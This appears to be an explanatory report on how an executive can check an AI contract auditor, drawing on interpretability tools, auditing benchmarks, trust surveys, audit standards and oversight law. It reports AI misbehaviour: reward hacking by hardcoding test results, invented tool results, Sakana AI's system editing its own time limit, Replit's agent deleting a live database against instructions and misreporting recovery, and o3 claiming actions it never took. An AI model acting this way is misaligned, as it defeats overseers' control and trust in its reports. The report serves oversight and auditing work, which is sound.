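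An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced it as a general-purpose tool. Researchers start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record an activation from the original, insert it into the copy's processing at a placeholder in a prompt, and ask the copy about it in ordinary language. They train the copy on questions whose answers they already know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the standard training material as conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation.

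Once an oracle is trained, researchers can ask it questions whose answers they don't know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to find out whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

### How much the tools add to questioning

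In *AuditBench*, tools beyond conversation helped the agent most clearly on models with a planted scepticism about AI regulation. With conversation alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. Seeing sparse autoencoder features related to AI regulation led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14.

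On the easiest models, the agent succeeded on average in 40.2 per cent of runs with conversation alone and 46.9 per cent with tools that read or alter internal activity. With the tools, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent on a harder group and fell by about 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Helper models that wrote varied prompts did better overall, without access to the models' internals.

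The agent sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model would cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model as the investigator, so a stronger one might make better use of the same features.

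In May 2026 Anthropic released a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The paper's abstract, quoted by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), reports that agents with this tool did better than the alternatives on an auditing benchmark, even without access to the audited model's training data.

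Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder on tasks closer to the finance chief's problem. In one, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. The researchers kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity during these inventions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that the model was representing the result as fake. The auditor's report on a contract it had failed to open might look like any other report, and a description like this could expose it. But the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use them to compare versions of the autoencoder.

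The tool was less useful for finding out why a model gave an answer. In another test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. Another model read a description of Qwen3-8B's activity and had to judge whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. The researchers' improvements to the tool raised its scores on most other tests, but not on this one. They also cite a study in which several tools of this type, including the natural language autoencoder, were no better than the written transcript for predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. So if the finance chief wants to know whether the approved-supplier list decided the warehouse verdict, rerunning the review without the list is still the more dependable test.

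### When the reading is another AI's report

Activation oracles' answers, natural language autoencoders' descriptions and often the labels on features are text from a language model. The auditor's explanation, which the finance chief already doubts, is the same kind of text. If she needs a reason to believe the auditor, she also needs one to believe the system that reads the auditor's activations. Using a third system to check the second would raise the same question again.

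The readings can be wrong. Bazzani and Mossing report that natural language autoencoders often produce false claims. They reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones and penalising false ones late in training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

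A correct answer from an oracle can also give false reassurance about how the oracle works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. If asked about the warehouse verdict, such an oracle would in effect reread the contract and suggest a likely reason, as the auditor might have done.

Tests on planted faults can end this regress in a way that more explanations can't. If an oracle identifies 90 of 100 planted causes and raises few false alarms, the finance chief has a reason to use it on similar cases, even though nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. The same applies to models that researchers train to explain themselves. She would also need a supplier willing to open its model to inspection, since an ordinary customer of a commercial model sees only the text it produces.

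### How the set-up changes the result

A success rate applies to the auditor and set-up tested. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor's results depend on the background material it receives. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions. A panel of three other models scored each behaviour from 1 to 10, usually in 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and material.

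For reward hacking, the average score depended heavily on the material the auditor received. With an unrelated set of real program files as inspiration, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores in the other two pairings were already near the bottom of the scale. When the auditor instead received records of how the target had behaved on a related test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

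The researchers got most of this rise by giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test, so the information in the records about the target's habits may not be the main cause. The abstract may have suggested better ways to provoke reward hacking. The effect also disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

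The target models were the same throughout, so an executive who received only one of these scores could have concluded that a model rarely cheats or that it often does, depending on the score. A contract auditor might be similarly sensitive to its instructions. The finance chief could have it review 30 contracts twice, once with only the purchasing policy and once with an added page on common liability traps, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ much, the report depends on her instructions as well as on the contracts.

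In one audit for sycophancy, the auditing model wrote its commands as plain text instead of executing them. The panel had no audit to review, and the target received a score at the bottom of the scale, the same score a well-behaved model would get. A contract auditor that fails to open a file could also produce a reassuring verdict, so the finance chief should ask how many files it could not read.

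### Labels that misdescribe the record

A log can show which pages the auditor opened, but few executives read logs. They are more likely to see labels that software derives from the logs, such as "verified" or "error corrected". In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) used planted faults to test such labels.

Eight models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers had recorded every correct value, so they could compare what the calculator returned, what the model used next and what the software reported. In one case the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, but the model continued with 6 and reached the right answer without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The software labelled the run as recovered but not verified.

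Both labels were correct under the software's rules, which counted only a repeated calculation as verification. But someone who read "not verified" would probably not guess that the model had replaced the calculator's result without reporting the change. Depending on the model, such silent replacements made up between 10 and 85 per cent of the faults that the software could classify. A reader could also make the opposite mistake, because a model stuck in a loop of repeated calculations would appear to be verifying its work.

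In a human review, the verification labels were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Whether models checked their work depended on the task. Several models sometimes repeated calculations in the arithmetic problems, but none did in a set of chemistry questions that used the same calculator. A supplier's claim that its auditor checks its own work may therefore be true for invoices but not for contracts.

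In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), practitioners responsible for AI safety described similar concerns. In the study, 71 people audited a shopping assistant with and without AI help. Their attempts to make the assistant misbehave succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time with help, compared with 4.0 per cent without it. But they often accepted the AI helper's judgements and draft reports with little change.

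Four practitioners then reviewed the results. They wanted to know what the audits had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure after a repair. They also regarded the auditing agents as systems that someone must maintain and evaluate. Four interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are, but the findings on context and labels give good reasons for them.

### Whether a second AI auditor helps

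The finance chief might buy a second AI auditor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20 per cent of faults for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent get past both. But systems that share components, such as a language model or a document reader, may fail on the same contracts.

Ghanem and Al-Bander model this problem with a method that engineers use for backup equipment. Some faults defeat every auditor that shares a component, and each auditor misses the remaining faults independently. Let γ be the chance of a shared miss and q the chance that one auditor misses a fault without a shared cause. If an auditor misses 20 per cent of faults and half of those misses are shared, then γ is 0.10 and

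0.20 = 0.10 + 0.90 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.111

The chance that two auditors both miss a fault is

0.10 + 0.90 × q² ≈ 0.111

The second auditor reduces the misses from 20 per cent to about 11, and adding more auditors can't bring them below 10. In a batch with 20 bad contracts, one auditor would miss four on average, two would miss 2.2, and a hundred would still miss two.

The 10 per cent limit depends on the assumption that some faults always escape every auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the true limit could be lower, or that there may be none. Faults could instead vary in difficulty, each with its own chance of escaping an auditor. The last column of this table uses a spread of difficulties that gives the same results for one and two auditors.

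| Number of auditors | Unrelated misses | Half of misses shared | Faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Tests of one or two auditors can't show which pattern applies. The model also assumes that shared components cause failures independently, and nobody has measured how often each component causes one. The figure of one half is a rough guess with some support. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. In their model, that corresponds to a shared portion of at most 46 per cent. Those judges rated generated text, and auditors may behave differently.

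A second auditor also adds false alarms if the finance chief investigates every contract that either system flags. If each system flags 5 per cent of the 380 sound contracts, for unrelated reasons, false alarms rise from 19 to about 37.

The executive could reduce the number of faults that both checks miss by choosing a second check that works differently from the AI auditor, much as independence rules for human auditors reduce shared interests. For example, a simple program could list every contract in which the word "loss" appears in a definition, and a lawyer could read those definitions. The program doesn't use the auditor's language model, but both would miss any definitions on the back pages if the scan they received left those pages out.

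People and separately built programs can still fail on the same cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Some contracts may likewise be hard for every reader, whether a person or a program.

Before paying for the second auditor, the finance chief could test both systems on the same 100 planted faults and count how many both miss. If each misses 20, about four shared misses would suggest that the systems fail for unrelated reasons, while 11 would suggest that they have many of the same weaknesses. If they shared nearly all 20, the second auditor would catch little that the first missed, and she would do better to spend the money on a lawyer.

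## Surveys and incidents in organisations

Several large surveys have asked managers how much they trust the output of AI systems, and the headline results seem to contradict each other.

### What executives tell surveyors

Some surveys suggest widespread caution about AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers that the software company SAS commissioned. In it, 66 per cent said they trust agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, while about three-quarters trust generative AI more broadly. The research firm IDC ran another survey for Sage, which sells accounting software. IT-Online reports that 71 per cent of finance leaders in that survey said they would reject an AI tool that was 99 per cent accurate if it could not explain its answers. *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter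 and Bindels, 2026) gives the sample as 2,275 people.

Other results suggest that executives trust AI a lot. Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting, found that 84 per cent of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no human had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* says the question was about AI output in an annual report. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of executives trust AI more than their own judgement, twice the share among staff who manage nobody. *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* (Dayanand) reports that 72 per cent of senior data executives would approve critical decisions by AI agents even when they could not review the rationale.

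| Sponsor | Who answered | What they said, as reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | About 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | They trust agentic AI | 66% |
| Sage | 2,275 finance leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | They would reject a 99% accurate tool that could not explain its answers | 71% |
| Workiva | Executives, in a sample of 2,272 professionals that included 847 at the top level | They are at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of unreviewed AI output in an annual report | 84% |
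| Charter | 503 executives at American companies who use AI at work | They trust AI more than their own judgement | 33% |
| Dataiku | 812 senior data executives in eight countries | They would approve agents' critical decisions without being able to review the rationale | 72% |

The last figure is the least secure, because it may describe one country instead of eight. It is also the oldest, from a survey that Harris Poll conducted in August 2025 for Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems. Khaleej Times (2025) gives the same 72 per cent among the results for the United Arab Emirates, where Harris Poll interviewed only 100 people. A partial copy of Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* confirms that respondents considered letting an agent make a critical decision without an explanation, but the percentage is missing.

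### How the results can all be true

"Trust" covers a wide range of attitudes, so a small change in a survey's wording can change the result a lot. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6 per cent said they fully trust AI agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025). Kulp (2025), in *‘But is that real work?’*, reports that 43 per cent trust agents only with routine tasks, 39 per cent only with supervised or less important work, and 8 per cent not at all. Someone who lets an agent sort invoices under supervision could truthfully say she trusts agentic AI in the SAS survey and does not fully trust it in this one.

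In SAS's 2025 survey, 33 per cent reported "complete trust" in agentic AI. An executive who compared that with the 66 per cent for 2026 might conclude that trust had doubled, but the 2026 figure probably also includes people who trust agents with reservations. Workiva's 84 per cent similarly combines 45 per cent who were very confident with 39 per cent who were only somewhat confident.

The survey questions also cover different things. Several more people read a paragraph of an annual report before publication, even if respondents are asked to imagine that nobody reviews it. An agent that pays suppliers may do harm before anyone looks. Trusting AI more than oneself is a comparison, so an executive who knows little about warehouse law could prefer the auditor's opinion on liability to her own while thinking poorly of both. Futurism describes a British survey in which 140 of 200 business leaders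 said they second-guess their own ideas when AI disagrees. That is more than twice the share in the Charter survey, but second-guessing an idea is a much weaker response than preferring the AI's.

People also don't always apply the principles they state. Dataiku (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the data executives it surveyed consider an accurate but unexplainable AI decision riskier than a wrong but explainable one. Only 19 per cent always require agents to show their work before approval, so at least 61 per cent hold the principle without always applying it. The finance leaders who would reject Sage's hypothetical tool may be no stricter in practice, since checking a real report takes more work than rejecting a hypothetical product.

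Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached outsiders or the board. Since 84 per cent expressed at least some confidence in unreviewed output, at least 10 per cent must have both reported such errors and expressed some confidence. These answers can be consistent, because an executive who knows of one error among several thousand outputs can still be somewhat confident in each of them, though even one error may be unacceptable to a company's investors.

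### Whether rejecting the unexplained tool makes sense

The finance chief could face the choice in the Sage question. A tool that is 99 per cent accurate would give her four wrong verdicts on 400 contracts. One that explains its verdicts but is only 95 per cent accurate would give her 20. To match the first tool, she would have to catch 16 of those 20 by reading the explanations, without overturning any correct verdicts. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who read explanations of law-school questions corrected fewer than half of the AI system's mistakes. If she did no better, rejecting the more accurate tool would be under-reliance, because it would leave her with more than ten errors instead of four.

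She might still have good reasons to refuse. In practice, the 99 per cent figure would come from the seller, who may have measured it on simpler contracts than hers. An explanation that cites clauses would also help her look for the remaining errors. The survey question removes the first reason by telling respondents how accurate the tool is, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with a tool whose accuracy they had to establish themselves.

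Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026) reports that 97.2 per cent of users in the SAS survey override AI recommendations at least sometimes. That figure alone is almost uninformative, because it counts someone who overrides one recommendation in a thousand together with someone who overrides half. The reasons are more informative. Respondents cited insufficient explanation more than twice as often as wrong output, according to Semafor, and some overrode recommendations that may well have been correct.

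A supplier could respond to this by adding explanations, and people would probably then override its product less often. That would be an improvement only if the recommendations they stopped overriding were correct, and the survey did not establish which ones were.

### What surveys paid for by vendors cannot show

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey found. Workiva's finance chief, for example, responded to the results by saying companies need platforms that connect AI to auditable data, which is what Workiva sells. In the Sage survey, 71 per cent said a move to "glass box" design, meaning software that shows its reasoning and sources, would strongly or critically improve a supplier's standing. Sage promotes its products on that basis. Charter, a workplace research and media company, has less obvious reason to prefer one answer.

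A commercial interest affects which questions people are asked and which results appear in the headline, but it does not make the answers false. For instance, Sage could have asked finance leaders how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and the answer would have been more useful to a buyer than the 71 per cent figure.

The SAS survey also found that 62 per cent of organisations with strong "trustworthy AI" practices reported high returns on their AI investments, compared with 4 per cent of those without them. The comparison can't show that adopting the practices would increase a company's returns, because well-run companies probably have both better controls and better returns, and people who are proud of their AI programme may overrate both.

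Readers often cannot tell whom a survey describes. Semafor presents the SAS results as executives' opinions, while Standart, a Bulgarian newspaper, describes the 2,699 respondents as managers and specialists in banking, insurance, life sciences and public administration. The difference matters because opinions varied with rank in the Charter survey. Among staff without management duties, 16.3 per cent trusted AI over their own judgement, about half the rate among executives. The rate among managers below executive level was 34.8 per cent, slightly higher than among executives, but the sample of 503 executives has a margin of error of about four points, so those two groups may not differ.

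Survey results can also change faster than behaviour is likely to. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 per cent allowed agents to make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Some companies may have reconsidered, but the 19-point fall could also mean that different kinds of companies answered.

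Errors then enter as others report the results. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, says that internal audits caught the AI mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board. According to Workiva's own announcement, the mistakes had reached them. The two accounts would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether the controls had worked.

The finance chief most needs to know whether people rely on AI too much, and even a perfectly conducted survey of trust would not measure that. Someone would have to check the output that people accepted, and none of these surveys included that check. Peck notes that Charter measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI's advice in important decisions. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people's stated trust did not match whether they followed the advice.

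Workiva's 26 per cent comes closest to measuring an outcome, but it counts only errors that internal audits found, so a company that never checks its AI output would report none. In Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), 80 per cent of 900 chief executives said they actively question or challenge AI outputs, but the survey does not record what answers they received or whether their questioning revealed any errors.

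### How oversight works in one laboratory

In KPMG's AI pulse survey, the most popular safeguard for AI agents, chosen by 52 per cent of respondents, was having a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, that such a person often lacks the means to do the job.

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory, not a company. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor must know what an agent can do, observe what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. They divide the supervisor's work into steering the agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards.

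In their clearest case, which concerns auditing afterwards, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed, then averaged those figures across the group. The results fell within the permitted range, and the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. When the researchers reviewed its procedure, they found it had used one fly to stand for all of them. If three flies moved at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, copying the middle one three times would also give the correct average of 10. With a different group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

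This resembles the warehouse contract that the auditor passed because it looked like earlier agreements. Someone who checked only the result would have approved the procedure too. The researchers found the fault by going back to the record of the agent's actions.

Such records can be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. A log of that length for each of 400 contracts would total almost three million words, too many for the finance chief to read.

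Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain why it acted is "a poor, if not harmful, substitute" for reliable records, because its account may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They base this on other researchers' work, since none of their laboratory cases depends on questioning an agent.

Their example of live monitoring is an analysis of when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, drew a simple graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, he would know at once that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph could still look plausible despite a smaller fault. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0 and MATLAB numbers them from 1, so an agent that moved data between them without adjusting for this would attach every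 label to the wrong frame of the video.

Passi and Singh conclude that people monitoring an agent need a few well-chosen warning signs more than a running log of everything it does. This seems sensible, but the evidence is thin. The laboratory team did not watch agents continuously, and the graph was used to check the analysis, not to monitor agents live. The argument that agents act too fast for people to follow rests mainly on other studies.

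The team also debated how far to steer an agent by writing the method into its instructions. An agent given few instructions had to make its own assumptions, and it did slightly worse in one small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Supplying the method is less of a problem for the finance chief, who wants correct verdicts more than a fair test. But she still has to think of the definition of consequential loss before she can tell the auditor to look for it.

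Users may also have less control over an AI system than they think, because the system may be able to change the limits they set. Passi and Singh recount how Sakana AI, which built an automated research system in 2024, limited the time each experiment could take. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

These few cases come from one laboratory and were chosen to illustrate the argument. Passi and Singh do not count how often each kind of oversight succeeded, but they do identify a problem that surveys of trust overlook. A person who must approve an agent's work without the time or information to examine it becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who can be blamed for a failure but cannot prevent it. The finance chief who signs for 400 contracts the night before a board meeting is close to that position. Passi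 and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand its records or order the work redone, and give those people time to do it.

### Asking an agent what it had done

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion, said that it had panicked, and told him that the data could not be restored by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

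The agent made three kinds of statement in the same tone. It said it had deleted the data, which was true, and Lemkin could confirm it by looking at the database. It said recovery was impossible, which the restored data showed to be false. It also said it had panicked, but no record could confirm this explanation, and the model may have learned it from people's writing, like the schoolbook account of addition.

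An executive who believed the agent's false and pessimistic answer would have given up data that she could have recovered in minutes. Most of the dangers in questioning an auditor come instead from reassurance. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the databases its agents use for development from live ones, which protects customers regardless of what an agent says about its actions.

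Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had documented a more elaborate kind of false answer three months earlier. It tested a version of OpenAI's o3 model before release and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model supplied a number and claimed to have run a program to generate and test it, though it had no tool for running code. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model claimed to have copied it incorrectly. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own.

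Each further question produced more invented detail, so an executive who judged the answers by how specific they were would have grown more confident as the conversation went on. Two checks outside the conversation exposed the claims: arithmetic showed that the number was not prime, and the researchers knew which tools the model had. The finance chief could make the second kind of check by asking her supplier, before any interview, which files and programs the auditor can open. If it then claims to have compared the warehouse contract with a register it cannot open, she will know the claim is false.

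Transluce hypothesised that one cause might be the removal of the model's earlier reasoning between turns. The tests used an unreleased version of a model that is now old, and Transluce was looking for such behaviour, so the results do not show how often a current auditor would do the same.

### A report that an outside reader checked

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report for which it had paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. People could find its faults without interviewing an AI system. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly written by one of his colleagues on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. The report also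 cited other nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model from OpenAI in preparing it. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or its recommendations.

That may be true, since a report can reach sound conclusions and support them with bad references. But the references were there so that readers could verify the argument, and the people who approved the report at Deloitte and in the department evidently had not checked them all. Library catalogues and court records were enough to expose the errors. Rudge's expertise told him where to look first, but a junior employee with a list of the references could have discovered in an afternoon that the cited book did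 not exist.

### What the cases leave unknown

In each case, the false statement became public because a record or a test contradicted it and someone wrote about it. Correct answers, such as an agent telling its user that a file is missing, go unreported, as do false answers that no one checks. The published cases therefore don't show how often AI systems misreport their actions, which could be once in every three interviews or once in every ten thousand.

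Incident reports also can't show how often questioning exposes a fault. Lemkin's agent told him the truth when it admitted the deletion, and many other users may have uncovered mistakes by asking a simple question without telling anyone. The finance chief therefore can't get either of the rates needed for Bayes' rule from a collection of failures.

She could collect some of this evidence herself. A colleague could save the answer each time someone asks the auditor a question, and at the end of the quarter the company could pick 100 answers at random and compare them with the contracts and the access logs. If five proved false, the true rate for answers of that kind would plausibly lie between 2 and 11 per cent. Choosing at random matters because people tend to check the answers that already sound wrong, and the answer about the warehouse sounded right.

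## What audit standards and oversight laws require beyond questions

Financial auditors routinely do work similar to checking a random sample of an AI auditor's answers against the contracts and access logs. A company's managers know its business better than any outsider, but they may also want to make it look good. Standard setters therefore limited how much an auditor can conclude from an answer long before software could answer questions.

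### Why an auditor cannot stop at an answer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American listed companies. *AS 1105*, one of these standards, defines "inquiry" as seeking information from knowledgeable people inside or outside the company. Under this standard, inquiry of the company's own staff, "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to conclude that one of its controls works or to make the risk of a wrong opinion on part of the accounts acceptably low.

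Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has a similar rule in *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*. Inquiry may reveal a misstatement, but it ordinarily can't establish on its own that there is none. In the finance chief's calculation with Bayes' rule, a bad answer likewise changed her confidence much more than a good one did.

Both rules are about questioning people at the company under audit, whereas the finance chief is questioning the system that did the audit. But she has to decide whether to accept its claim about the 400 contracts, much as a financial auditor decides whether to accept a set of accounts, and both the claim and the answers come from the system. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so asking 20 more questions would not solve her problem.

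Professional auditors sometimes only ask questions too. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, gives "only performing inquiries" as an example of an inadequate response to a risk of fraud. The standards describe other procedures that auditors can add, and the finance chief could use four of them.

| Procedure | What a financial auditor does | What the finance chief could do |
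|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents or physical assets | Read the warehouse contract, including its schedules |
| Outside confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from a third party | Ask the warehouse to list every amendment and side agreement |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Compare the invoices with the cap on price rises |
| Reperformance | Carries out a procedure again independently | Have a lawyer apply the purchasing policy to some contracts without seeing the verdicts |

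All four work on an AI auditor without anyone needing to know how it reaches its verdicts. Suppose the warehouse charged $50,000 a month in the first year. With a cap of 3 per cent a year, the most it can charge in the third year is

$50,000 × 1.03² = $53,045

An invoice for $54,500 would mean either that the auditor misread the cap or that the warehouse is overcharging.

Outside confirmation can expose a fault that no question to the auditor would reveal. The FRC's standard suggests asking the other party to an agreement whether anyone has modified it. Perhaps the head of procurement agreed by email that the warehouse would not be liable for damage during its renovation, and nobody put the email in the contract folder. The auditor could then describe the folder faithfully and completely and still reach the wrong verdict.

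Reperformance has to be independent, because a system that overlooked the definition of "consequential loss" once may well overlook it again.

The finance chief should also ask whether the batch of contracts was complete, because the PCAOB requires auditors to test the completeness of information that a company gives them. If the company paid 430 suppliers last year and the auditor reviewed 400 contracts, up to 30 suppliers may be working under contracts that nobody reviewed, or under no contract. The report could then mislead the board even if it is right about every contract it covers.

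Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who picks particular items to test cannot project the results to the rest. The finance chief picked the warehouse contract herself, so she has to draw a random sample of the other 399 contracts to learn about them.

### Relying on an expert in another field

International Standard on Auditing 620 lets an auditor use the work of an expert in a field she has not mastered, such as an actuary's work in the audit of an insurer. She must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and understand the field well enough to define the task and judge whether the result is adequate. She must also check that the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, and examine the important assumptions, methods and source data. She remains fully responsible for the audit opinion.

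An executive could rely on an AI auditor on similar terms, without understanding its internal computation. The PCAOB's rules on specialists who work for the audited company show how much checking to do. An auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the specialist's work matters more to the conclusion, the risk of error is higher, the company has more influence over the specialist, or the specialist has less skill.

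Most of these checks apply to the contract case. The source data are the pages the system received. One assumption is the system's definition of "standard for the trade", and the finance chief can ask a lawyer whether that is reasonable. The method includes retrieving selected passages instead of reading each contract in full. She should also look for limitations in the report, such as a note that 11 files were unreadable, since the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the restrictions and disclaimers in a specialist's report.

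The PCAOB lists professional certification, experience and reputation as evidence of a human specialist's competence. An AI system needs a different test, because it may pass a professional examination and still miss definitions in a contract's distant schedules. How well it finds faults planted in similar contracts is better evidence.

### Paying and checking auditors differently in Gujarat

It is hard to assess an auditor's objectivity by asking about it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different approach in Gujarat, an Indian state that required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors had a reason to please their clients.

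The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these back-checks.

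Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the existing system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

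The experiment tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also didn't directly compare checking with questioning, because the regulator didn't question any group of auditors more closely. But an auditor willing to invent a reading could presumably also invent an explanation for it, and a second measurement at the chimney doesn't depend on that explanation.

The lesson about payment also applies to the company that sells an AI auditor. If the head of procurement chooses the system and can cancel the subscription, the supplier has a reason to adjust it to raise few objections to procurement's contracts. The board's audit committee could instead choose and pay for the system, and link part of the fee to the results of back-checks.

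Back-checks may work differently for an AI auditor than for a human one. A human auditor who expects a back-check has a reason to measure carefully, but the contract system will not read a contract more carefully because a lawyer might reread it. Its accuracy improves only if the supplier acts on the results. The recheck still gives the finance chief independent evidence, which theory shows can be far stronger than a reassuring answer. Rereading 40 of the 400 contracts at an hour and a half each would take 60 hours.

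### What European law asks of a human overseer

To guard against AI errors, many governments require a person to oversee the system. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or judge individuals' creditworthiness. A system that reviews a manufacturer's supplier contracts probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the article is a useful guide to what lawmakers expect a reviewer to do.

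Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article expects them to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

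These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has moved the start date for the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

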